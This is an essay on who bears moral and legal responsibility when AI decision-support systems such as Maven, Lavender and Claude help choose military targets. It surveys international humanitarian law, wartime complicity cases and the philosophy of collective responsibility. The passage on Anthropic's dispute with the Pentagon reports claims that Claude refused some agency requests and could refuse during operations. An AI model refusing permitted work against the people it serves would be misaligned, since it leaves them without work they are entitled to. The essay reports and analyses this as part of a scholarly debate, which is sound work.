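The ICRC's commentary and the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated "wilfully" as including recklessness, while judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have generally read their statute as requiring more. The UN mission's finding that the United States was reckless at Minab would therefore support a war crimes charge under the first standard but might not under the second. None of the three states has joined the ICC, though the court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member.

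The mental element is especially hard to apply to an officer who sets a threshold. The officer may be practically certain that some civilians will die by mistake, but so is any honest planner of a large air campaign, however careful. If that knowledge were enough for guilt, every such planner would be a criminal. A prosecutor would have a better case against an officer who knew that most of the added names were wrong and ordered attacks on them anyway.

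Commanders can also be liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* sets out the test in Article 86 of the Protocol. The superior must have known of the breach, or had information that should have led to that conclusion, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. This test covers a general who ignores reports that officers are approving strikes without reviewing the targets. It is less useful when no subordinate has committed a breach and the harm comes from a database that everyone reasonably trusted.

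### The debate about decision support

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, examine the legal questions for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They find broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools to inform their judgments and that there is some limit to this reliance, but they don't claim to know where the limit is. They worry that speed and automation bias could turn a commander into a passive approver, so that a decision-support system works in practice like an autonomous weapon. They report a similar warning from the ICRC that such systems may undermine the judgments about context and values that the law requires.

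Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine that did the analysis better could satisfy the rule. The wording counts somewhat against this, since "those who plan or decide" most naturally means people. Even so, a slow human check has no legal value in itself. An officer who examines a building for an hour and overlooks the playground may have verified it less well than a program that flags the playground in a second.

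A more practical proposal is to examine the software before anyone uses it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that these reviews should cover decision-support systems that influence how armed forces use their weapons. Reviewers could check how often a classifier is wrong at a given threshold, and what its users must verify for themselves. States haven't settled whether they must review these systems.

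The main international talks offer little help so far. A group of government experts in Geneva has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The talks have not yet produced a treaty, and one confined to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, the Gospel or Lavender in their ordinary use. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could add decision support to these talks, start separate ones or rely on existing rules. They think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three.

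### Legal duties and moral responsibility

Article 57 makes it difficult to defend the planners of a strike by pointing to the officer who approved it, or the officer by pointing to the crew. Several people can have duties concerning the same house, and one person's failure does not cancel another's duty. This is close to Blomberg's view that one person's blame does not reduce someone else's.

Article 57 gives duties to both the planner and the crew, but that doesn't settle which of them is more to blame. The law has practical reasons to give duties to more than one person. Two people checking a target are more likely than one to notice a playground, so it can make sense to require both to check even if only one of them really chose the target. Having a duty also doesn't determine how guilty someone is for failing in it. A lifeguard has a strict duty to save a drowning swimmer, but that doesn't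 make a careless lifeguard as guilty as the person who pushed the swimmer in.

States also wrote these rules for themselves, and wanted rules their enemies would accept. The same precautions apply to an invading army and the army defending against it. An invading officer who verifies every target, chooses the most careful method, and refuses every disproportionate strike complies with Article 57. If the invasion is unjust, McMahan would say the officer still wrongs the defending soldiers he kills, because they have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

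## Are engineers, data labelers and model developers responsible for the deaths?

Article 57 imposes duties on people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Most people who make targeting software do none of these things. They are civilians who work for companies, and many finish their work long before a strike.

Suppose four people who had never heard of the family contributed to the strike on its house. A worker labeled the pictures used to train a program to recognize vehicles and buildings. An engineer built that program into a targeting product. A developer at another company trained a general language model, which the engineer later added to the product. An executive signed the contract to supply the product to the armed force.

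### Are programmers the real deciders?

The view that assigns the most responsibility to engineers, data labelers and model developers is that software only carries out choices people made when they wrote it. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes weapons that find and attack targets without supervision as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions.

Robillard defends a related view, that there are "no killer robots, just us". In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that if an autonomous weapon were a genuine agent, able to respond to moral reasons, it would bear responsibility itself. It might also have rights, and sending it to war could wrong it. If it isn't an agent, it is a set of human decisions in physical form. In a shorter version, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference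 whether software or office workers following procedures carry out those decisions.

The argument applies easily to decision support, since hardly anyone thinks Maven is a moral agent. If an armed force gave its analysts a rule to flag every man who often changed phones, whoever wrote the rule would share responsibility for the men they flagged, and the same would be true if the rule were written in code.

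Programmers often don't write the rule a targeting system follows. They choose the training data and the goal, and the software derives the rule from them. Israeli officers said Lavender derived its identifying features this way. The programmers may not know exactly what rule the software has derived, but they can test it, and releasing it untested is a choice they make.

Robillard holds everyone in the causal chain responsible, including the people who use the software, according to what they knew or should have known about the harm and how far they could have acted differently. He doesn't claim that programmers alone decide.

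The main objection to the strong view is that designers determine how a system will behave, but not when or where it is used. A programmer can write software that marks any truck carrying a rocket launcher, but someone else decides to use it over a particular town and attack what it marks. Wood (2024) argues that there will almost always be people who are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows.

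"Everything" is an overstatement, because an officer may reasonably trust a manufacturer's false claim about the error rate. Frowe's bomb designer also lets other people decide when to use the bomb, and is still responsible. But a bomb has few uses besides destruction, while a program that recognizes trucks could also help an aid convoy avoid them. The objection is therefore stronger for software with many uses than for software that engineers built to find people to attack. It is weaker still for an engineer who adjusts the software at a headquarters during a campaign, because that engineer knows which country the targets are in and roughly what they are.

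### Miller's account of joint responsibility

Miller (2025) thinks the makers and users of a weapon can both be responsible. If leaders deploy an autonomous weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

He explains shared responsibility through joint action. People act jointly when each intentionally does a part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a goal they all have, and when none of them would have that goal without the others. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

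In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts in a drone crew study video of the man and correctly conclude that he is. The crew's commander gives the order and the operator fires. Miller holds that all of them, including the soldier, are jointly responsible for killing him. The analysts only supplied knowledge, but they supplied it so that someone could act on it, and the operator would not have fired without it.

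An engineer who builds a product to help an armed force strike its enemies seems to be in a similar position to the analysts. A labeler who doesn't know what the pictures are for doesn't share that goal, so she isn't part of the joint action, even if the software couldn't work without her labels. The developer of a general model would probably have trained it even if no armed force had wanted it, so it is hard to count the training as part of a joint action with the military. Adapting the model for classified military work might count.

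Mistakes are a problem for this account. The engineer, the officer and the crew may all have wanted to kill a militant, and none of them had the family's death as an end. Miller's drone crew kills the right man, so his example doesn't settle who is responsible when a crew kills the wrong one. His remark about information is more helpful. An engineer who knew that the product often mistook homes for weapons stores and kept quiet shares responsibility for the family's death. The shares need not be equal, and Miller would generally punish commanders more than their subordinates.

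### What engineers and labelers control

Engineers decide what a reviewer can easily see. They can put the age of a satellite image beside the building it shows or bury it in a menu. They can also rank strike options by speed or by the expected harm to civilians. These choices affect every target shown on the screen, and engineers can foresee this because predicting how people will use a screen is part of their job. Palantir made such a choice when it added a check on old intelligence after the Minab strike.

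A single engineer usually has more power to warn than to stop the work. If managers can hire a replacement within weeks, a resignation may change little. An engineer who tells managers and users that the product doesn't check for outdated records may save more people than one who leaves silently. An engineer with rare expertise is harder to replace and could delay a product or insist on changes.

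Labelers have much less knowledge and power. In February 2019 the journalist Lee Fang reported in The Intercept that Google's work on Project Maven had relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. They identified objects in images so that algorithms could learn to do the same. They worked through a company called Figure Eight, which paid some of its workers as little as a dollar an hour. According to Fang, the Maven workers did not know that the images were for a military project.

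A data labeler who doesn't know what her work is for can't foresee a strike, and she isn't at fault for not knowing if nobody gave her a reason to ask. She can stop at any time, but she would lose the income and somebody else would label the next picture.

Her effect on any one strike is also probably tiny. Suppose the software would have marked the family's house as a weapons store unless at least 500 labels had been different. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of those labels has a degree of responsibility of 1/500, because 499 others would have to change before the result depended on it. But suppose all the labelers were following an instruction to mark any building with a wide metal door as a store. Changing the instruction would have changed all 500 labels, so the instruction has a degree of responsibility of 1. The person who wrote it probably also knew what the pictures were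 for.

### Google's staff and executives

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai about the company's contract for Maven. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google had said that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. But a program that only finds vehicles in drone video can still help an analyst who is looking for vehicles to attack. The US military had brought Maven's image recognition to its base in Somalia four months before the letter. Several companies worked on the project, so its use there doesn't show that Google's software contributed to any particular strike.

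Maven's purpose became harder to miss as the program grew. Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* lists it among the programs in which the Pentagon wanted to use AI to pre-select possible targets faster, while leaving the decision to kill with a person. An engineer who joined such a project after that could not easily claim ignorance of its role in targeting.

About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract for the project when it expired the following March. The protest shows that employees can have power together that none of them has alone, but also that this power is limited, because Maven continued with Palantir in Google's place. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project, but there is no good evidence that it saved lives.

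The employees could answer that they had a reason not to help with killing they thought wrong, whether or not someone else would do it. That is a good reason to leave, but it doesn't make leaving the best way to protect the people at risk. If the replacement company tests its software less carefully, leaving could put those people in more danger.

Executives usually know less than engineers about how a product fails, but they know who the customer is and can order the engineers to investigate. Only executives can demand terms such as reports of mistaken strikes or the right to suspend service. In May 2018 The New York Times published emails in which a senior Google scientist advised colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the Maven contract. The emails are evidence that senior staff expected controversy, though not that they expected unlawful killings. In February 2025 Google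 dropped a promise, made after the protest, not to develop AI for weapons.

### Claude and the Pentagon

The developer of a general model may see little of what its users do on a classified network. The Pentagon used Anthropic's language model, Claude, inside Maven, and Anthropic tried to limit by contract what the Pentagon could do with the model.

According to Anthropic's account of the dispute, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government users. That September it insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave his department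 six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of a BBC report, Maven's data went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for senior staff. Neither of Anthropic's remaining restrictions ruled this out if a person approved each strike, and the dispute was not about this use. Anthropic had supplied the model for classified military work, so it could have foreseen this kind of use even if it never saw a target. Its refusal to allow some uses therefore doesn't clear it of responsibility for the uses it permitted.

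Anthropic called the designation "unprecedented and unlawful" and sued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the decision in a CNBC interview on 20 November by saying that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the blog Freedom Bunker that quotes the interview. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that it had kept only two restrictions. Michael may have been describing the earlier terms, or he may read the remaining ones more broadly than the company does.

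The courts have so far split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a potential operation under its terms of use. The law did not require the Pentagon to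 show a hostile motive.

The case also bears on how much control a developer keeps over its model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority still held that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations. If that is right, a developer can influence a strike through dispositions it trained into the model months earlier, even if it can't shut the model off.

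Leaving a model willing to help with a certain kind of task would then also be a design choice, but only if the model can recognize that kind of task. If an officer asks a model to summarize a file on a naval building, and nothing in the file mentions a school, the developer could hardly have trained the model to refuse because children are inside.

No replacement was ready when Hegseth gave his order. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). As of 11 September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, more than seven months after the order, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC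 report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites people familiar with the matter who said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon had meanwhile signed contracts with OpenAI, xAI and Google, eight years after Google's staff protest.

If Anthropic had been able to remove Claude on the first day of the war, the removal would have mattered more than in October, when the Pentagon had other models, but it might not have saved lives. Central Command already had its list of targets. Without Claude, its staff might have attacked fewer places, or they might have attacked the same places after checking them less well.

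Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. In his interview that day, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities", which leaves open whether it was using Claude for anything else.

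### The Zyklon B trial

A supplier can commit a crime by helping someone else commit one. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B. This cyanide pesticide was normally used to kill lice and other vermin in clothing and buildings, but the SS also used it to murder people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The accused were the owner, Bruno Tesch; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and a technician, Joachim Drosihn.

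The United Nations War Crimes Commission later published a report of the trial. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts:

- The SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B.
- Tesch & Stabenow had supplied the gas.
- The accused knew that its purpose was to kill people.

The argument was mainly about what the two men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's own report of a meeting about killing Jews with the gas. Tesch denied knowing that it was used to kill people. The evidence against Weinbacher was less direct, but he ran the firm during Tesch's long absences and could see its business papers. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them.

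The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that even if Drosihn knew what the gas was for, he could not be guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent its supply. By that reasoning, an executive who can cancel a contract is at greater legal risk than a labeler or junior engineer who can't.

Later tribunals, including the one for the former Yugoslavia, developed a general test for aiding a crime. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that it assists the crime but doesn't need to want the crime to happen. The help doesn't need to be indispensable, so a supplier can't escape liability simply by showing that a competitor would have made the sale. The Rome Statute's main rule on aiding is stricter, because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A seller who knows about the killings but cares only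 about the money might be guilty under the tribunals' test and not under that rule.

Zyklon B also had a lawful use, so having many uses doesn't by itself protect the developer of a general-purpose model. The difficulty is proving what the developer knew. A developer may know that an armed force uses its model in targeting and that some strikes will kill the wrong people, but this isn't knowledge of a crime, because a mistaken strike may not be criminal. Even if it is, the developer has to know that the model is helping with crimes, and on a classified network the developer may be unable to find out whether the model suggested a target or only tidied up a report.

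A company may learn more about how its model is used during a contract. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that a helper need not know exactly which crime will follow, if he knows that one of several probably will. Since September 2026, any company supplying a model for American targeting has been able to read the UN mission's finding that the Minab strike was a war crime. That finding is much weaker evidence of a supplier's knowledge than the bookkeeper's testimony against Tesch, because it concerns one attack, the White House rejects it, and nobody has shown that a language model helped to choose the school. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if officers had told the developer that they were using its model to select targets they knew to be civilian.

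An executive could also avoid learning how an armed force uses the model by signing a contract under which the force reports nothing about it. That executive might be hard to convict of aiding a crime. But Robillard's standard includes what people should have known, and an executive who sells software for choosing targets should ask who is being killed with it.

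## Can responsibility be spread so widely that no one is answerable?

The labeler can truthfully say in their defence that they had never heard of the war, the crew that they had only coordinates, and the executive that they never saw a target. If everyone who contributed to the strike on the family's house can offer a defence like this, the surviving relatives may find nobody to blame for unjustifiable deaths.

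The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. It arises when every contributor has an excuse even though the group as a whole does not. A kill chain offers contributors at least three excuses, and one good excuse is enough for each of them.

| Excuse | Who might offer it | Why the whole command can't |
|---|---|---|
| "I did too little" | A labeler whose pictures had no detectable effect | Its members and suppliers together did everything the strike required |
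| "I knew too little" | A missile crew with only coordinates | Somebody in it knew who lived there, or could have found out |
| "Someone else would have done it" | A reviewer whose rejected files go to a colleague | Nobody outside it was going to bomb the house |

The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) argues in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* that groups cause most serious harms of modern life, and that individuals rarely make a difference to them. He reasons that if people are accountable only for the effects they produce themselves, then no one is accountable for what they do together.

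### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may behave in ways that its makers and operators could neither predict nor control, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer, the commander and the machine are all poor candidates for blame when such a weapon picks the wrong target. He concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war.

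The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap can occur separately. Hundreds of people contributed to SIOP-62 and did most of its targeting manually, so it had the problem of many hands without any learning machine. A single person who built and released an unpredictable weapon would create a responsibility gap alone.

Decision support mostly fits the problem of many hands. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong, so its mistakes were foreseeable even though nobody could say which names were mistakes. People also approved the strikes, however briefly, so human choices contributed at every stage.

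A responsibility gap can still arise when a person has formally approved an attack. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She authorizes every shot, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for the mistakes, and thinks an armed force that blamed her would be exploiting her. The software agents that Davidovic worries about could create a similar gap by filtering what a commander sees.

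### Answering for what the group does

Kutz's solution starts with the Allied raid on Dresden in February 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz nevertheless holds all of them accountable for the firestorm, because each had a "participatory intention", an intention to do his part in the group's act. Under his "complicity principle", people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does together, and Kutz says this holds "independently of the actual difference I make".

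For Kutz, everyone who takes part is accountable in some form, but what others may demand of them depends on their position and their relation to the victims, so a tail gunner need not deserve the same treatment as the commander who ordered the raid. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine suggests that the Dresden crews owed regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. He thinks there would be something morally wrong with an airman who said he didn't care because his own bombs hadn't changed the death toll.

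One objection is that Kutz gives up on causation too quickly. A crew whose bombs set a street on fire caused that fire, even if another aircraft would have started it a minute later. So the crew can't truthfully say it caused nothing, and we can rebut that excuse without appealing to its intention. Kutz's principle also makes an airman accountable for the deaths when all his bombs fell in an empty field. But we normally hold people to account for a harm because what they did helps to explain it, and his bombs explain none of the deaths.

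Kutz's principle also leaves out people who don't know what they are part of. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, he accepts that it doesn't apply in the usual way to polluters, who together damage the environment without intending to do anything together. The labeler is more like a polluter than an airman. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) expands the principle to cover people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, which would include an engineer who knows what the targeting software is for and works on it only for the salary. It would still leave out the labeler, but the managers who kept the project's purpose from her can't claim the same ignorance.

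### The look-out who fell asleep

Bazargan-Forward grounds responsibility in a person's role. *Complicitous Liability in War* (Bazargan 2013), published under his earlier name, describes a gang that plans to rob a bank and kill the witnesses. The gang's look-out falls asleep on a balcony. The robbery would have gone ahead without her, so she contributes nothing. A neighbor with a rifle overhears the plan and can stop the murders only by shooting her, because her body will fall beside the getaway car and make the others give up. Bazargan-Forward thinks the neighbor is permitted to shoot her. In his view, she is liable because she took on a role whose function was to help the robbery succeed.

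Bazargan measures liability partly by how much a role is supposed to contribute, whatever its holder achieves. An ineffective soldier fighting an unjust war can therefore be liable to attack even if a taxpayer who contributed just as much is not. A soldier who serves only for the pay and doesn't care about winning can also be liable, because he still intends to carry out the role. Bazargan makes an exception for ineffective conscripts who would face long imprisonment or worse for refusing. By this measure, a reviewer who passes every file can't plead that the strikes would have happened anyway, because the reviewer's role was to help decide which strikes went ahead.

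McMahan suggested to Bazargan that the look-out might be liable because she is culpable, not because she belongs to the gang. Bazargan replies that we could then prevent a murder by killing someone on the other side of the world who was trying and failing to commit an unrelated one, which seems strange. Other critics think that a person doesn't lose the right to life merely by having an intention that has no effects. Even if Bazargan is right, his conclusion is about whom others may harm to prevent a wrong, so it doesn't settle how much blame the reviewer deserves afterwards.

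### Deliberators and executors

In later work, Bazargan-Forward divides acting into deciding what to do and doing it, two functions that different people can perform. The "deliberator" has authority over the "executor" and supplies the purpose of the executor's act. Blomberg (2024) explains in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* that the deliberator can then be accountable for the wrongful purpose of that act.

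Bazargan-Forward applies this to war. Political and military leaders give soldiers' acts a purpose, and the leaders' motives determine that purpose. A soldier can't shed it while under their authority. Suppose a minister orders attacks on a district's fuel depots to punish its residents. An analyst who nominates a depot for sound military reasons then unknowingly serves a vindictive purpose. The minister must answer for that purpose despite never having heard of the depot.

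The theory also deals with the excuse that someone else would have done it. In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a "Mastermind" hires an assassin to kill a politician, but the assassin has already agreed to do it for a client who pays more. Mastermind's offer changes nothing, and the assassin soon forgets it. Bazargan-Forward still holds Mastermind accountable for the murder. A general who ordered a strike that another headquarters had already ordered would be in much the same position.

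Bernstein, in *Reasons and Luck*, objects that this makes too many people accountable. Suppose two masterminds each hire an assassin to kill the same politician. The first assassin's bullet kills him, and the second's passes through the place where he had just been standing. If a mastermind can be answerable for the death without having caused it, it is hard to explain why only the one who hired the successful assassin should be. Bernstein also worries about people who join a bad organization to reform it. A military lawyer who stays in a brutal command to block its worst strikes seems to deserve credit, yet the theory implies that the command's purposes taint the lawyer's work. Payton (2024) questions whether the executor literally acts on the deliberator's reasons, as the model is naturally read.

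The theory has a more basic limit for the family in the example. The command's purpose was to kill a militant, and that purpose may not have been wrong. The mistake was in the identification, so the family's complaint is about carelessness.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard offer an answer to the responsibility gap in autonomous weapons. They accept that it would be unfair to blame people for weapon behavior they couldn't foresee. But they argue that people who design, develop or deploy such a weapon could knowingly take a "moral gambit", in which they hope that nothing unforeseen happens and agree beforehand to bear the responsibility if it does. Nobody could order them to agree, and taking the job wouldn't count as agreeing. The armed force would have to give them what they need to choose well, including interpretable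 models, records of how the system was developed, and regular audits.

Taddeo and Blanchard think a person may accept responsibility for a weapon's unforeseen effects only if the weapon's purpose is non-lethal, such as disabling equipment. With a lethal weapon, that person would be gambling with other people's lives, which they think no one may do. We therefore can't use their proposal to decide who should answer for an unforeseen killing by a lethal weapon, because they hold that no one should have used the weapon.

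The proposal faces another objection when applied to decision support. An officer who knows that a tenth of the names on a list are wrong doesn't need to volunteer for responsibility, because the mistakes were foreseeable. If the officer could not have known about them, volunteering doesn't change that and might only create another moral crumple zone. A volunteer can still help a family that wants someone to explain what happened, because the volunteer has agreed to take their questions.

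### Advice that a commander can't understand

Simpson thinks software may shift responsibility within the military. His example is the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would play only once in 10,000 games. Expert commentators were shocked, and one of the judges at first thought the move was bad. Later analysis suggested that the move had won the game.

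Military software might show the same "unpredictable brilliance". It could advise a commander to send a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. Because the advice contradicts everything she has learned, she can't evaluate it on its merits. She can only consider the system's general reliability, which is the responsibility of the people who tested and approved it. Simpson concludes that if she follows the rules for using the system, she isn't to blame when its advice turns out badly, even if the advice was ordinary, but she can't claim any praise either. He places responsibility mainly on those who authorize and regulate the system. As with autonomous weapons, he thinks that perhaps nobody is blameworthy for a mistake if the system met the right standard.

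But Go is a game with fixed rules, and a later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times. No armed force can test its software against a real enemy that often, and Simpson admits that training can't remove the need for trust. The argument also fits advice about maneuvers better than claims about targets. A commander may be unable to tell whether a surprising tank attack is brilliant, but she can have someone check whether a building is a school. AlphaGo was also designed only to maximize its chance of winning. If engineers gave a military program the same goal and no instruction to spare civilians, it might recommend something effective that a commander ought to refuse.

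### Blaming the organization

Some wrongs may belong to a group and to none of its members. Suppose a board of three approves a strike if a majority thinks the building is military and a majority thinks the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks the building is military but the harm is too great. Cara thinks the harm is acceptable but doubts that the building is military. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the board approves the strike, although two members think it would be wrong.

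The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that a group can reach judgments that its members don't share, and can be responsible in its own right. On their account, a group is responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the choice and obtain evidence about it, and controls what it does. A military command can meet all three conditions.

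In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), the political scientist Neta Crawford makes a similar case about civilian deaths in America's wars. She distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", deaths that nobody intends but that an organization's rules, weapons and routines predictably produce. She treats a military organization as an imperfect moral agent because it can learn about such deaths and change its procedures. The Minab strike looks more systemic than accidental, because the military had been warned about its database and had updated old records before.

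Individuals may use the organization's responsibility to avoid blame for their own decisions. The Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Even in the voting example, somebody wrote the rule that allowed the strike, and that person is at fault if the problem was foreseeable. Punishing an organization can also be unfair, since taxpayers may have to pay the fine and staff cuts may affect people who objected.

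Some of what a victim's family is owed can come only from an organization. A dismissed analyst can't repair a database, open classified records or pay compensation on behalf of a state. The command can owe these things whether or not any of its members is also to blame, so blaming the command doesn't mean excusing them.

### What could the family be told?

A practical test is whether someone could tell a victim's family who should answer, and for what. A computer log isn't enough, because it might show which officer approved the strike and when, but not whether the officer had any evidence to examine. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) calls mistaking traceability for accountability one of the most common confusions in this debate. Telling the relatives that everyone in the chain shares responsibility is little better than showing them a log, because it gives them nothing to ask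 of anyone in particular.

In the case of the officer with the score and the map, the family could get a useful answer. The officer should answer for the approval, and the planners for the pace and the screen. The labeler may owe nothing. Whoever made militants' homes a permitted target should explain why that was worth the risk to families. The state owes an account of what happened and probably compensation, even if an inquiry finds that no individual was at fault.

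The families in Minab could get part of such an answer, because officials and journalists have traced how the school stayed on the target list and who cut the civilian-harm teams. But the Pentagon has not told them who approved the attack.
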